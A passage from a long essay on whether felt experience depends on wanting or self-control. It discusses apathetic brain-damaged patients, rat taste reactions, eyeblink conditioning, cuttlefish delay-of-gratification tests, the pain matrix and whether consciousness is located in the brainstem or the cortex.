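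Berridge and Robinson conclude that the reactions reflect how good or bad a taste is to the animal, not just how sweet it is. People who have developed an aversion to a sweet food say that it tastes as sweet as before but has become unpleasant, and hungry people find sweet things more pleasant but no sweeter. In the same circumstances, rats' reactions change in the same direction as people's reports of pleasantness.

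This does not settle whether the rat feels anything. Berridge and Robinson state that the processes behind reward need not be subjective, and they put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks. Rats make similar mouth movements even after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the brain above it, so some of the machinery must be in the brainstem. When those connections are intact, damage higher in the brain can change the reactions, which suggests that they are more than reflexes but does not establish that they are felt. *Learned liking versus inborn delight* is more sceptical. It notes that people widely assume a liked taste gives pleasure, although the only psychological evidence for this has been tongue movements in animals and newborns, and it raises the possibility that sweetness motivates without giving pleasure.

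The best reason to think the rats feel pleasure is indirect. Berridge and Robinson argue that people given dopamine-blocking drugs still report conscious pleasure. If rats are sentient at all, it would be surprising if they reacted normally to sugar but got no pleasure from it. A rat that enjoyed sugar but would never cross its cage for more would have a pleasant experience with almost no appetite.

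That would be a problem for Barlassina and Hayward, who think a pleasant experience includes a command to have more of it. They could reply that the rats do obey the command a little, by licking and swallowing. In one experiment, rats without dopamine swallowed enough of the food researchers put in their mouths to maintain their weight, although they did not swallow more after going without food, as normal rats would. Some motivation to keep tasting food may therefore remain after the motivation to look for it is gone.

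Even if the pleasure is real and the rats want nothing, we cannot assume that suffering works the same way. We can fairly easily imagine contentment that does not urge anyone to act, but agony like that is harder to imagine.

### Awake without drive

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described a 25-year-old businessman who had brain damage after a wasp sting. He lay awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and showing no interest in anyone, but he could play high-level bridge when prompted. Doctors have since found the same loss of self-activation after small strokes, carbon monoxide poisoning and lack of oxygen. The damage usually affects both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help start and organise actions. Laplane and Dubois named the condition "auto-activation deficit" in a 2001 paper. In a review of that paper,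 Baars (2002) described these patients as having "too much peace of mind".

In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004), the neurologist Michel Habib describes two men whose small strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. One, a retired police officer of 64, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without it, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. He was fully conscious, knew where he was, and said he felt neither sad nor anxious.

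The other was a 60-year-old professor who had been so energetic that he started work at three in the morning. "I have no appetite, no need for eating; I only eat by principle," he said. He did some teaching out of routine and attended board meetings, where he never spoke first. In seven years he never complained, never seemed bored, and never began a conversation with his neurologist. He could sit silently in front of the examiner for very long periods. When the examiner finally asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

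These patients are close to the reverse of Strawson's Weather Watchers, which have desires but cannot act on them. Unlike the completely locked-in man who asked for soup and curry, the professor could have walked to the kitchen at any time.

### Whether they feel hunger and pain

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* states that people with this condition do experience hunger and pain but lack the will to react. If so, they would be the cases we need, because they have unpleasant feelings but no motivation to end them. But the evidence for this claim is weaker than it sounds.

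The article's main patient, Mr. M, had two large brain tumours, one of them pressing on his basal ganglia. He dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. He realised he was drowning but was strangely unperturbed. When he saw his daughter jump in to save him, he pushed himself to the surface and came up gasping. His wife later said he would have starved if she had not made him eat. Yet he never complained of hunger, and Scientific American includes no report from him of feeling any. His calm under water suggests that he did not suffer much there. He could have got a breath by kicking his legs but did not particularly want one, unlike Scott Smith, who was desperate for a breath while paralysed with curare.

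The article also mentions an 18-year-old whose parents left her in the shade on a beach. When the sun moved round, she stayed where she was for hours and suffered second-degree burns. Scientific American says that she felt the heat. Michel Habib, who gives her age as 19, attributes the incident to intense inertia and reports only what she did. Sunburn tends to hurt most several hours after exposure, so she may have felt little more than warmth while there was still time to move. The case would be far stronger if she had said afterwards that she was in agony but stayed put.

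The professor's own words count against the magazine's claim, at least for hunger. He said that he had no appetite, not that he was hungry and could not be bothered to eat. An elderly teacher with the condition could still judge that an event was bad, but it no longer hurt her. She described her nephew's death as tragic and said that before her illness she would have been devastated, "but now, it's really not such a big deal".

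There are two main theories of what has gone wrong. Michel Habib thinks the damage breaks a circuit that turns the emotional value of things into action. Laplane thought the basal ganglia normally keep the frontal part of the brain active, and that it falls idle without them. Habib's theory more easily allows for feelings that no longer affect behaviour, because the value of a thing could register before the break in the circuit.

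*Disconnecting force from money* (2008) reports a test of a similar idea. Patients squeezed a handgrip, sometimes as hard as the researchers told them to and sometimes for money, with stronger squeezes earning more. The researchers concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the evaluation of possible rewards. This is the best evidence that something like caring about a reward survives in these patients without prompting them to act. But a brain can evaluate a sum of money without the person feeling pleased at the prospect, so the result does not contradict the patients who say they feel very little.

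### Whether they want nothing

These patients still have some motives. The professor got out of bed, ate and taught because he thought he ought to. If desires can rest on a judgement that something is worth doing, as Chalmers suggests, then he had desires, though he felt no pull from them. Patients also answer questions and carry out tasks when others encourage them, which requires at least a willingness to go along.

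Some patients have stronger urges than normal. One of Laplane's patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and another could not stop counting ceiling tiles. The condition can occur without compulsions, and Michel Habib's professor seems to have had none. But a patient who lies motionless for hours and says he thinks of nothing may still be doing something in his head.

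People with akinetic mutism have even less drive. They are awake, and their eyes may follow a visitor around the room, but they hardly move or speak. The cause is often damage to the inner surface of both frontal lobes, around the anterior cingulate cortex. *Free Thinking*, a 2018 report from BIDMC, a Boston hospital, describes a study of brain injuries that disrupted people's will to act. The injuries were in many different places, but all were in areas connected to the anterior cingulate.

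In *A Postscript on Free Will*, Francis Crick describes a woman with damage in this region. She was a patient of Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, probably the one Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described in a 1983 paper. She lay quietly in bed with an alert expression. She did not speak of her own accord, but her nods suggested she understood questions, and she could slowly repeat sentences. After a month she had largely recovered. She said she had been able to follow conversations and had not been upset at being unable to communicate. She said she had not talked because she had "nothing to say", and her mind had been "empty". Crick's first thought was that she had lost her will.

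Damasio also describes a patient he calls Mrs T, whose stroke had damaged both frontal lobes. She could make normal movements, such as pulling up her bedcovers, and after much coaxing she might say her name. When she began to answer questions months later, she was certain she had felt no anguish. Damasio thinks she had hardly any thoughts, and no feelings, during those months.

The woman in Crick's account is the better evidence that someone can be conscious and want almost nothing. If she followed conversations, she heard and understood them, but she seems to have had no wish to join in. She was probably not suffering, though. Neither woman described anything as unpleasant, so neither is an example of someone suffering without wanting it to stop.

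### How far to trust the reports

People who recover may have forgotten what they experienced, as patients may after an anaesthetic, although the woman who followed conversations evidently remembered something of her illness. *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man whose condition lifted for short periods, several times after a seizure. Between these spells he made no effort to move, eat or go to the toilet, though he would answer questions and follow simple commands. During one good spell he was curious about what had changed in his life, particularly the sale of his beloved fishing boat, but would not believe that he had had a stroke. He may have remembered little of the time in between, or his injury may have made him unable to accept that he was ill, and either would make him a poor witness to what the condition had been like.

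The account given by Michel Habib's professor relies less on memory, because the examiner asked him about a silence that had just ended. His answers were the same for years. But such questions are usually about thoughts, and a person can have no thoughts worth mentioning while feeling a stiff neck or a dry mouth. "Empty" might mean that he had no experience at all, or only that nothing in it seemed to matter. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank* defines mental emptiness as an absence of self-reported thoughts, which is all that researchers can observe directly, and notes that only some patients with loss of self-activation have it.

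The condition may also distort patients' answers. Searching one's memory takes some initiative, and "nothing" is the easiest answer to give. A patient who will not reach for a glass of water may also not search for a faint discomfort. Examiners could partly reduce this problem by asking specific questions, such as whether the patient's mouth is dry and how unpleasant that is, since these patients usually do well when someone else directs them.

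A rapid, temporary recovery would help too, because it leaves less time to forget. Pharmaceutical Technology reports on a man named Richard, whose akinetic mutism lifted for a while when he took the sleeping drug zolpidem. The effect disappeared if he took it for more than a couple of days in a row, so the nurses saved it for birthdays and family visits. Doctors could ask such a patient about that same morning, and ask again on another occasion to see whether the account was consistent.

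Some of the most useful evidence comes from comparing a patient's reports at different stages of recovery. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. At first he spoke and acted only when prompted. When doctors asked, he said his mind was completely empty and he had no emotional reactions, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. Three years later he was choosing films and going shopping, and he reported more emotion and mental activity, and his first dreams since the illness.

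LD's scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive both improved by about 75% between the assessments at 15 and 36 months, but his ability to plan and organise complex activities hardly improved. He is only one patient, and he may have described his emotions more readily because he had more drive, not because he felt more. Still, his recovery is consistent with the case of the professor, who had no appetite and did not complain, and it suggests that feeling is more closely connected with wanting than with planning.

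## Whether feeling requires the ability to wait for a reward

LD, the kitchen worker whose heart had stopped, regained much of his emotion and drive while his ability to plan hardly improved. Waiting for a larger reward takes some planning as well as wanting, so his case gives one reason to doubt that feeling depends on the ability to wait. But scientists who wanted a practical way to tell which creatures are conscious have made a serious argument for the opposite view.

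### The argument for a link

A child who leaves one sweet on the plate in order to get two later has to resist the sweet in front of her. Something in her brain has to keep the sweet she can't see influencing her behavior despite that temptation. If this requires consciousness, any creature that can wait in this way is conscious.

Crick and Koch (2003) suggest why the brain might need a conscious system that allows time to think and plan. They think that much of what people do is quick, stereotyped and unconscious, and they call the systems responsible "zombie modes". One zombie mode, for example, opens the hand to the right width as someone reaches for a glass. A brain that relied only on zombie modes would need a vast number of them, one for every kind of situation. Having a few, plus a slower conscious system, is more efficient.

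Koch turned this idea into a test in his book *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004), whose final chapter appeared in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. Zombie modes operate in the present and don't need short-term memory. A zombie mode can control an immediate handshake when someone holds out a hand, but not one that has to wait until after a delay. Koch therefore proposed making an animal, a baby or an uncommunicative patient wait a few seconds and then make a choice, such as holding back an instinctive response. A creature that can do this without long training must be using a planning system, which in people is closely linked to consciousness. He considered the test good enough for sleepwalkers, monkeys, mice and flies.

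By this reasoning, a creature that passes a test of waiting for a reward is probably conscious, but one that fails might also be conscious and just bad at planning. To show that feeling requires the ability to wait, one would need a reason to think that consciousness cannot exist without some ability to anticipate the future.

In *The mathematics of mind-time* (2017), the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that a mind exists only where a system can infer the consequences of its own future actions, and so choose between possible futures rather than merely react to the present. If he is right, a creature confined to the present moment would not be conscious. But his condition is much easier to meet than the test in which a child must wait to get two sweets instead of one. Someone who pulls a hand out of hot water may be acting on a prediction that reaches only half a second ahead. A person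 can also foresee that waiting would bring two sweets and still eat the first one, because waiting requires giving the later reward more weight than the immediate one.

### Learning across a gap

Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported the best-known experimental evidence in 1998. They tested whether volunteers who heard a tone that predicted a puff of air to the eye would learn to blink before the puff came. In one version, confusingly called "delay conditioning", the tone was still sounding when the puff arrived. In the other, called "trace conditioning", a short silence separated the two. In a typical trace experiment, the tone lasts a quarter of a second and the silence half a second.

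Volunteers learned to blink without a gap between the tone and the puff whether or not they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff, but with a gap, only those who had noticed learned. People with amnesia from hippocampal damage learned normally without a gap and failed with one. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* quotes Clark and Squire's conclusion that learning across a gap "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge".

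*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* explains why a gap might make this difference. A brain cannot have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events and every interval between them, so it has to pick the tone out from everything else going on and remember it through the silence. This amounts to forming a hypothesis that the tone matters. When the two events overlap, the brain doesn't need to make this selection.

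A later experiment on mice fits this account. Flashing lights, which presumably distracted the mice, made them worse at learning that a tone predicted a foot shock if there was a gap between the tone and the shock, but not if the shock followed immediately.

Clark and Squire's experiment was small, with no more than seven people in any group, according to lecture slides from Northwestern University. A more basic limitation is that "awareness" in this experiment means knowing that one thing predicts another. The volunteers who never worked this out were still awake, heard the tones and presumably felt every puff. The same was true of the people with amnesia, who could not learn to connect a puff of air with a tone that had stopped half a second earlier.

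### Later challenges

Sea slugs can also learn across a gap in time, with only a few nerve cells. Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues (2011), in *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients*, reply that the same ability can have different origins. Insects, birds and bats all fly, but their wings evolved separately and work differently. Slugs may likewise learn through direct connections between cells, while people use a flexible network that seems to depend on consciousness. This is a fair defence of the claim about people, but it makes the test much less useful, because we most need a test for animals whose brains are unlike ours.

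Some people seem to learn from pictures they do not consciously see. Researchers flash a picture very briefly and hide it with another, then give a mild electric shock. Volunteers start to sweat slightly at the hidden picture, but mainly when it shows something threatening, such as a snake, a spider or an angry face. Critics answer that the volunteers may have consciously seen more than the tests of awareness could detect. Bekinschtein and colleagues accept that threatening pictures can probably produce this kind of learning unconsciously, but consider the evidence on neutral pictures inconclusive.

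The third challenge comes from Bekinschtein and colleagues' own patients. They gave the tone-and-puff test, with a gap between the tone and the puff, to 13 people diagnosed as vegetative. Two learned to tense the muscles around the eye only after the tone that predicted the puff, and four did so after both that tone and one that predicted nothing. *Fishnition*, a paper on consciousness in fish, counts such results against the link between this learning and consciousness. Bekinschtein and colleagues conclude instead that the learners were partly conscious, and they point out that the patients who learned went on to regain awareness. Their conclusion is quite plausible, since many unresponsive patients can imagine playing tennis on request. But anyone who uses the learning to decide which patients are conscious cannot also use those patients to confirm that the learning requires consciousness.

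Volunteers whom Bekinschtein's team sedated with propofol learned nothing, as the link between consciousness and learning across a gap predicts. However, *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* cites other reports of such learning under anaesthesia and during sleep. These reports are weaker evidence against the link than they seem, because a sleeping or anaesthetised person may be dreaming, and therefore conscious.

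I find none of those objections as serious as the next one.

 

The gap between signal and puff may not matter. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, had 80 students respond to coloured shapes and to tones and air puffs, in what looked like two unrelated tasks. For three groups of 20, one shape always came just before the puff and overlapped with it. The researchers told one group which shape it was, told another only that the tasks were related, and told the third nothing. By the end, all 20 students in the first group knew the connection, compared with 16 in the second and 9 in the third. The first group began blinking at the right shape almost at once. The third group attended to both shapes and puffs throughout, but did no better than a fourth group for whom no shape predicted the puff.

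An earlier study, *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans*, used the same procedure as Clark and Squire's group and found learning only in people who had noticed the connection between the stimuli, whether or not there was a gap between them. If these results are right, knowing about a connection helps people learn it even when they don't have to hold an event in mind across a gap. That would remove much of the experimental support for the idea that consciousness exists to link events separated in time.

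Such learning is not necessarily conscious. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) list simple cases, with no time gap between the linked events, in the spinal cords of mammals and in cats that had lost the middle and front of the brain.

### Cuttlefish that wait

Learning across half a second is very different from turning down food. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested whether cuttlefish would turn down food in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021). They modelled the experiment on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited. The researchers tested six juvenile cuttlefish, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Cuttlefish Show Impressive Ability to Exert Self-Control*. Two more refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence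 by snubbing sub-standard snacks*.

Each cuttlefish faced two chambers, one with food it could eat at once and one with food it liked better, behind a door that opened only after a delay. When it approached one chamber, the researchers removed the food from the other, so it could not have both. The animals waited for up to 50 to 130 seconds. They waited if they had learned that the door would open, which suggests that they were not just slow to eat the poorer food. Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'* quotes Schnell as saying that they sometimes turned away from the immediate food, as if to distract themselves. Children, chimpanzees and parrots do something similar.

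The cuttlefish that waited longest also did best on a second task, in which they learned that one of two stimuli meant food and then had to learn the reverse. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, list rapid reversal learning among several abilities that conscious perception seems to help with in people. If waiting belongs to the same group, we would expect animals that are good at one to be good at the other. But the study tested only six animals, and a cuttlefish in better health might do better at both tasks. Mason and Lavery also describe a cat without its upper brain that learned a reversal, though slowly.

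The researchers suspect that cuttlefish are patient because of how they hunt. Cuttlefish spend long periods camouflaged and motionless, and according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast-learning cuttlefish pass snacking test*, waiting may let them choose better food. Rats, chickens and pigeons hold out for only a few seconds, Schnell writes in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows*. How long an animal waits seems to depend heavily on how its species gets its food, and hardly anyone would infer from this difference that a rat feels less pain than a cuttlefish.

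### Weighing harm against reward

Waiting for a reward is different from a motivational trade-off, in which an animal balances competing motivations, such as avoiding injury and getting food. The thirsty rat that takes a shock to reach water is making a trade-off, but it is not passing up a reward now for a better one later. Conversely, a cuttlefish can wait for a shrimp without risking harm.

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, review the experiments. In one, thirsty rats had to cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. They drank gradually more as the researchers made the tunnel warmer or the drink sweeter, so neither temperature nor sweetness simply overrode the other. The physiologist Michel Cabanac took results like this to mean that rats convert cold, thirst and sweetness into a common currency of pleasure and displeasure. Electric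 shocks drive hermit crabs out of their shells, but it takes a higher voltage if the shell is a good one or the crabs smell a predator. Bumblebees will land on an unpleasantly hot feeder if its sugar solution is much stronger than the alternative. They choose before landing, so they must be relying on what they learned earlier.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also makes trade-offs, with only 302 nerve cells. Researchers put a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both harmful, between the worm and a smell that usually signals food. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or it has not eaten for a few hours. Three nerve cells are sometimes enough to make this trade-off. Two detect the attractive and harmful chemicals, and their signals to the third make the worm more likely to go forward or turn back. Hunger makes crossing more likely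 by weakening a loop that normally amplifies the warning signal.

Brown and Birch argue that we can explain what the worm does without mentioning feeling, or even any representation of the food, though they do not claim that it feels nothing. Hermit crabs compare many properties of a shell, including some they remember, and bees connect heat and sugar with particular places. Brown and Birch think such trade-offs provide some evidence of sentience, but it is far from conclusive because so much depends on the mechanism. They describe four mechanisms that would involve feeling and three that would not. In one of the four, an animal's feelings shape a habit while it is learning, but it need not feel anything when it later acts on the habit.

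A cuttlefish that waits for shrimp may feel tempted by the nearer food and resist it. Or it may wait out of habit, either because it enjoyed the shrimp it ate in training or because an unconscious reward signal trained it. We can't tell which is true from the waiting time alone.

### A timer that waits

A device made from a few cheap components could choose between one token now and ten in a minute. Suppose it reduces the value of a reward by 2% for each second of delay. It then values the ten tokens at 10 × 0.98⁶⁰, or about 3, which is more than 1, so it waits. If someone changes the reduction to 5%, the ten tokens are worth only about 0.5, and the device takes the single token.

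If the ability to wait were enough for feeling, changing one number would give the device feelings, which probably nobody would accept. A defender of the link can say that the device isn't really delaying gratification, since it wants nothing and has no temptation to resist. That is correct, but then the argument depends on wanting and temptation, which an impatient creature can also have.

Koch required creatures to pass his test without extensive training, which excludes some devices of this kind, and he warned that the test might not work for machines at all. But a built-in rule can produce similar behaviour in animals. Brown and Birch describe parasitic wasps that lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and have to decide when to leave one patch for a possibly better one. A wasp could in principle feel a growing urge to move on. Some species instead seem to follow a fixed rule, under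 which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met in the patch.

To test whether an animal relies on more than a simple timer, researchers could distract it while it waits, as the flashing lights distracted the mice. Distraction would not affect a simple timer, but an animal that was actively keeping the better food in mind should give in sooner. This result would show that waiting took attention, but not that the animal felt anything.

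### Infants and impulsive patients

Newborn babies are the most obvious counterexample to the claim that feeling requires the ability to wait for a reward. They cry when a nurse pricks their heel, but nobody expects them to give up milk now for more milk later. Koch, who proposed the delay test, evidently thought newborns were conscious of pain and pleasure, since he wrote in the same chapter that he doubted they were conscious of much more than that.

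Birch goes further, arguing that there is a realistic possibility that human fetuses are sentient from the start of the second trimester. He also stresses that having experiences does not imply any level of rational ability. Someone who thinks feeling requires the ability to wait for a reward could still deny that newborns feel anything. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain, and few doctors would defend that now. But babies cannot tell anyone what they feel, so the case that they feel pain rests on their behaviour, physical stress responses and similarity to older children who can.

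Adults with damage to the frontal lobes can say what they feel. In 2010 Manuela Sellitto and colleagues found that people with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes were more inclined than others to take a small reward now over a larger one later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had found no such impatience in a similar group in 2005, so the effect may depend on exactly where the damage is. Impulsive patients of this kind still complain of headaches and enjoy their dinner, and even people who had had a lobotomy winced at a pinprick.

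These patients have usually lost only some of their ability to wait. Someone who takes £20 today over £40 next month may still wait ten minutes for a bus. The patients are good evidence that a weaker ability to wait does not mean weaker feeling, but babies are better evidence about what happens when the ability is missing altogether.

Pain makes people less patient. Brown and Birch cite evidence that people in pain overvalue immediate relief, take more risks and prefer immediate rewards to later ones. Brown had argued earlier that pain captures attention and so makes it harder to weigh one need against another. A person in agony may be unable to wait for anything, so it would be strange if feeling agony required the ability to wait.

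### Frankfurt's wanton

Perhaps feeling requires a deeper kind of self-control, the ability to favor some of one's own desires over others. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a creature without this ability a wanton. A wanton acts on its desires but does not care which of them moves it to act. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks some adults may be too.

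Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to win. When he takes the drug, he feels defeated by a force he does not regard as his own. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also want to avoid the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt uses the comparison to explain what makes someone a person with a will that can be free or unfree. He does not suggest that the wanton's cravings are less real or that withdrawal would hurt him less.

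Frankfurt uses "wanton" for a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on. A wanton need not be impulsive, because Frankfurt allows that wantons can reason about how to get what they want. A wanton child who wanted two sweets more than one could work out that she had to wait, and do so without caring whether she acted on her desire for two sweets or her desire to eat one now. So the ability to delay gratification does not show that a creature takes any stance towards its desires.

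Wantons have no stance on which of their desires should move them, but suffering does not require one. To suffer from a pain is to mind it, which means wanting it to stop. This is a desire about an experience, not about other desires, and a wanton with toothache can have it as strongly as anyone does. The reluctant addict also suffers from the shame of giving in, which only a creature with a stance on its own desires can feel.

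## Where consciousness is located

Suffering may not require self-control, but it could still depend on brain tissue that people also use to control themselves and to act. The question of where consciousness is located can be about function or anatomy. The functional question is which job in the mind experience belongs to, such as perceiving, choosing or monitoring the body. The anatomical question is which parts of the brain have to work for a person to experience anything. Someone can know the answer to one of these questions without knowing the answer to the other.

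If experience is part of choosing actions, a creature that could not choose actions would feel nothing, whatever its brain looked like. But feeling and action might only use neighbouring tissue, in which case a single stroke may end both even though neither depends on the other.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes supramodular interaction theory, which links experience to action unusually directly. According to the theory, many of the brain's systems work separately, and experience lets them influence one another when they compete for the same skeletal muscles. For example, a swimmer under water feels both the urge to breathe and the need to hold their breath, which make conflicting demands on the chest muscles. The theory holds that conflicts over smooth muscle, such as the muscle that controls pupil size, are not felt. Its other examples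 of felt conflict include enduring pain for some gain and delaying gratification.

In laboratory studies, people reported stronger feelings when they held two incompatible intentions to move than when their intentions were compatible. This suggests that conflict over movement affects experience, but not that experience requires it. Someone looking at a clear sky has an experience without any apparent conflict over how to move. Competition between actions is also not enough to produce experience, since, as Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out, the basal ganglia can release one action and hold back competing actions unconsciously.

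### Supports and seats

Brain damage that ends all experience may have destroyed something experience needed rather than the place where experience occurred.

In the late 1940s, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that stimulating small groups of cells in an animal's brainstem activated its whole cortex, and that damage there could leave the animal drowsy or comatose (Merker, 2007). The brainstem might therefore be where experience occurs, or it might only keep the cortex awake so that experience can occur there. Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* describes four ways the brainstem and cortex might work together. At one extreme, experience depends only on connections within the cortex, and at the other, the brainstem can sustain it alone. In all four, the cortex needs activation from the brainstem to work normally in a waking person, so severe brainstem damage should usually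 end consciousness.

In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), the neurologist Antonio Damasio relies partly on evidence from brain damage. He says that every patient he studied who had completely lost consciousness had brainstem damage, and that even very large injuries to the cortex do not have the same effect. We would expect this pattern even if the brainstem only supported consciousness and was not where it is located.

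Another reason for Damasio's view is that the brainstem receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and he thinks consciousness begins with feelings about the state of the body. This is a claim about function, and evidence from coma patients cannot show whether it is true. He also uses "consciousness" to mean knowing that one is an individual, which is narrower than experience. He allows that someone with brainstem damage could have a mind that does not belong to anyone. If that mind had experiences, it would be conscious in the ordinary philosophical sense despite the brainstem damage.

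### Brain activity in people who feel no pain

Pain is easier to study than consciousness in general because researchers can cause it and ask people about it. When they scan the brains of people in pain, the same areas usually become more active. These include the thalamus, which passes signals from the body to the cortex; the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain; the anterior cingulate cortex; and areas that process touch. Researchers often call these areas the "pain matrix", and some treat activity in them as a sign of pain.

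Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned the brains of two people born unable to feel pain because of a faulty SCN9A gene, and four people with normal pain, while pressing a narrow tip against the back of each person's right hand. The two groups felt the tip about equally strongly, rating the sensation 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10 on average. The people with normal pain rated its painfulness 3.2 out of 10, while the other two said it did not hurt at all. Yet both of them had the usual activity in the pain matrix, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

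A study of only six people could easily miss a real difference. But two of them had this activity without pain, so activity in these areas, as a scanner measures it, does not guarantee pain. The areas may respond to anything sudden and noticeable on the skin. They could still contribute to pain in a more specific way, because a scanner averages over so many nerve cells that it may miss a pattern that occurs only when something hurts.

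Some researchers think they have found a more specific sign of pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes a study of 114 people that identified a pattern of brain activity researchers could use to predict how much pain an individual reported. In a second study, with 17 participants, blood flow rose and fell with a person's pain ratings only in the upper back part of the insula. However, *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* cites research in which activity in the pain matrix did not follow the intensity of the pain and depended heavily on whether a stimulus was new, expected or the focus of attention. Even a measure that closely tracks pain in people who feel it can be misleading in someone who does not.

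The dispute affects patients who cannot speak for themselves. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* notes that some researchers had inferred from the pain matrix that minimally conscious patients can feel pain. *Disorders of Consciousness* describes a study in which researchers gave strong electric shocks to a nerve in the arm of 15 patients diagnosed as vegetative. The midbrain, the thalamus and the first cortical area for touch responded in all of them, but the next touch area did not. The missing response would be good evidence that the patients felt no pain only if feeling pain requires activity in that area.

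### Feeling without the insula

The insula seemed to be the brain area most likely to be necessary for feeling. Some researchers, notably the neuroscientist Bud Craig, argued that every emotional feeling depends on its front part. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this on a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain to a herpes infection. All aspects of feeling were intact. Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, quote an interview with him. When asked how he would respond if told that his mind was somebody else's, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place.

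In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015), Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues studied pain in another survivor of the same infection, a 55-year-old man they call Roger. He had lost 90% of the insula, 99% of the anterior cingulate cortex and all of the amygdala. They put one of his hands in water at 0°C and asked him to keep it there as long as he could. A curtain hid the tank, and he did not know whether the water would be cold or warm. They repeated the test on four days and had him rate either how intense or how unpleasant the pain was.

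Roger's ratings reached the maximum on three of the four days and came close on the other. On average he took his hand out after 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He grimaced, his heart rate rose, and on the third day he shouted, "I want it out!" In warm water he reported no pain. His apparent oversensitivity needs checking against a better matched group, because the healthy men were younger, averaging 29 years, but there is little reason to doubt that he was in pain.

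His scores for unpleasantness were as high as his scores for intensity, and he understood the difference between the two. He told an interviewer that pricking his finger for a diabetes test was painful but did not bother him as much, because he had to do it. Berthier and colleagues had attributed pain asymbolia to damage around the insula. Feinstein and colleagues point out that those patients had damage on only one side, that it often extended beyond the insula, and that nobody had replicated the finding. Surgeons have also treated chronic pain by damaging part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Many patients worried less about their pain afterwards, but Feinstein and colleagues found only two studies that measured responses to painful heat or cold, and in both, the ratings of pain and unpleasantness went up after surgery.

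Roger's illness occurred 27 years before the experiment, so other parts of his brain had had time to take over. Feinstein and colleagues think this is probably what happened, and reason that if other areas can take over, the lost areas are not necessary for suffering. They are right, but the lost areas may still be where suffering normally occurs. Similarly, a person can live well after donating a kidney, even though that kidney had been filtering blood.

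We also can't tell what Roger's pain now depends on. His brainstem and thalamus were largely intact, as was much of the cortex that processes touch. The researchers tried to scan his brain while he was in pain, but he moved too much for the images to be usable.

Roger's case does not separate feeling from wanting, because he kept both. Damage around the anterior cingulate cortex can leave people awake but with almost no drive. Roger had lost nearly all of this cortex, yet he badly wanted his hand out of the water. Feinstein and colleagues note that most patients without drive also have damage to the nearby supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. That area may matter more for drive than the part Roger lost.

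### Children born without most of the cortex

Solms and Panksepp say that recent research "demonstrates unequivocally" that consciousness does not depend on the cortex in the way most scientists assume. They concede that the case of the man without an insula disproves only Craig's version of the cortical view, since most of the man's cortex remained. For the rest of the cortex, they rely on experiments in which researchers removed animals' neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

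The brainstem view originated with the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, whose work Merker describes. They removed large pieces of cortex to treat epilepsy, using only a local anaesthetic, and talked with their patients throughout. In a 1954 book based on 750 such operations, they reported that removing cortex had never interrupted a patient's consciousness, even while they were cutting. They concluded that the key mechanism of consciousness lay in the upper brainstem and worked together with the cortex. The operations do not rule out a cortical view, because they always left much of the cortex in place, and that may have been enough to sustain consciousness.

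Merker goes further than Penfield and Jasper and argues that the upper brainstem can sustain experience alone. An animal has to combine what it needs, what is around it and what it can do into a single choice of what to do next. He thinks the upper brainstem makes this possible, and that this is why creatures are conscious. Someone could accept his claim about where consciousness is located and reject his claim about what it is for, or the other way round.

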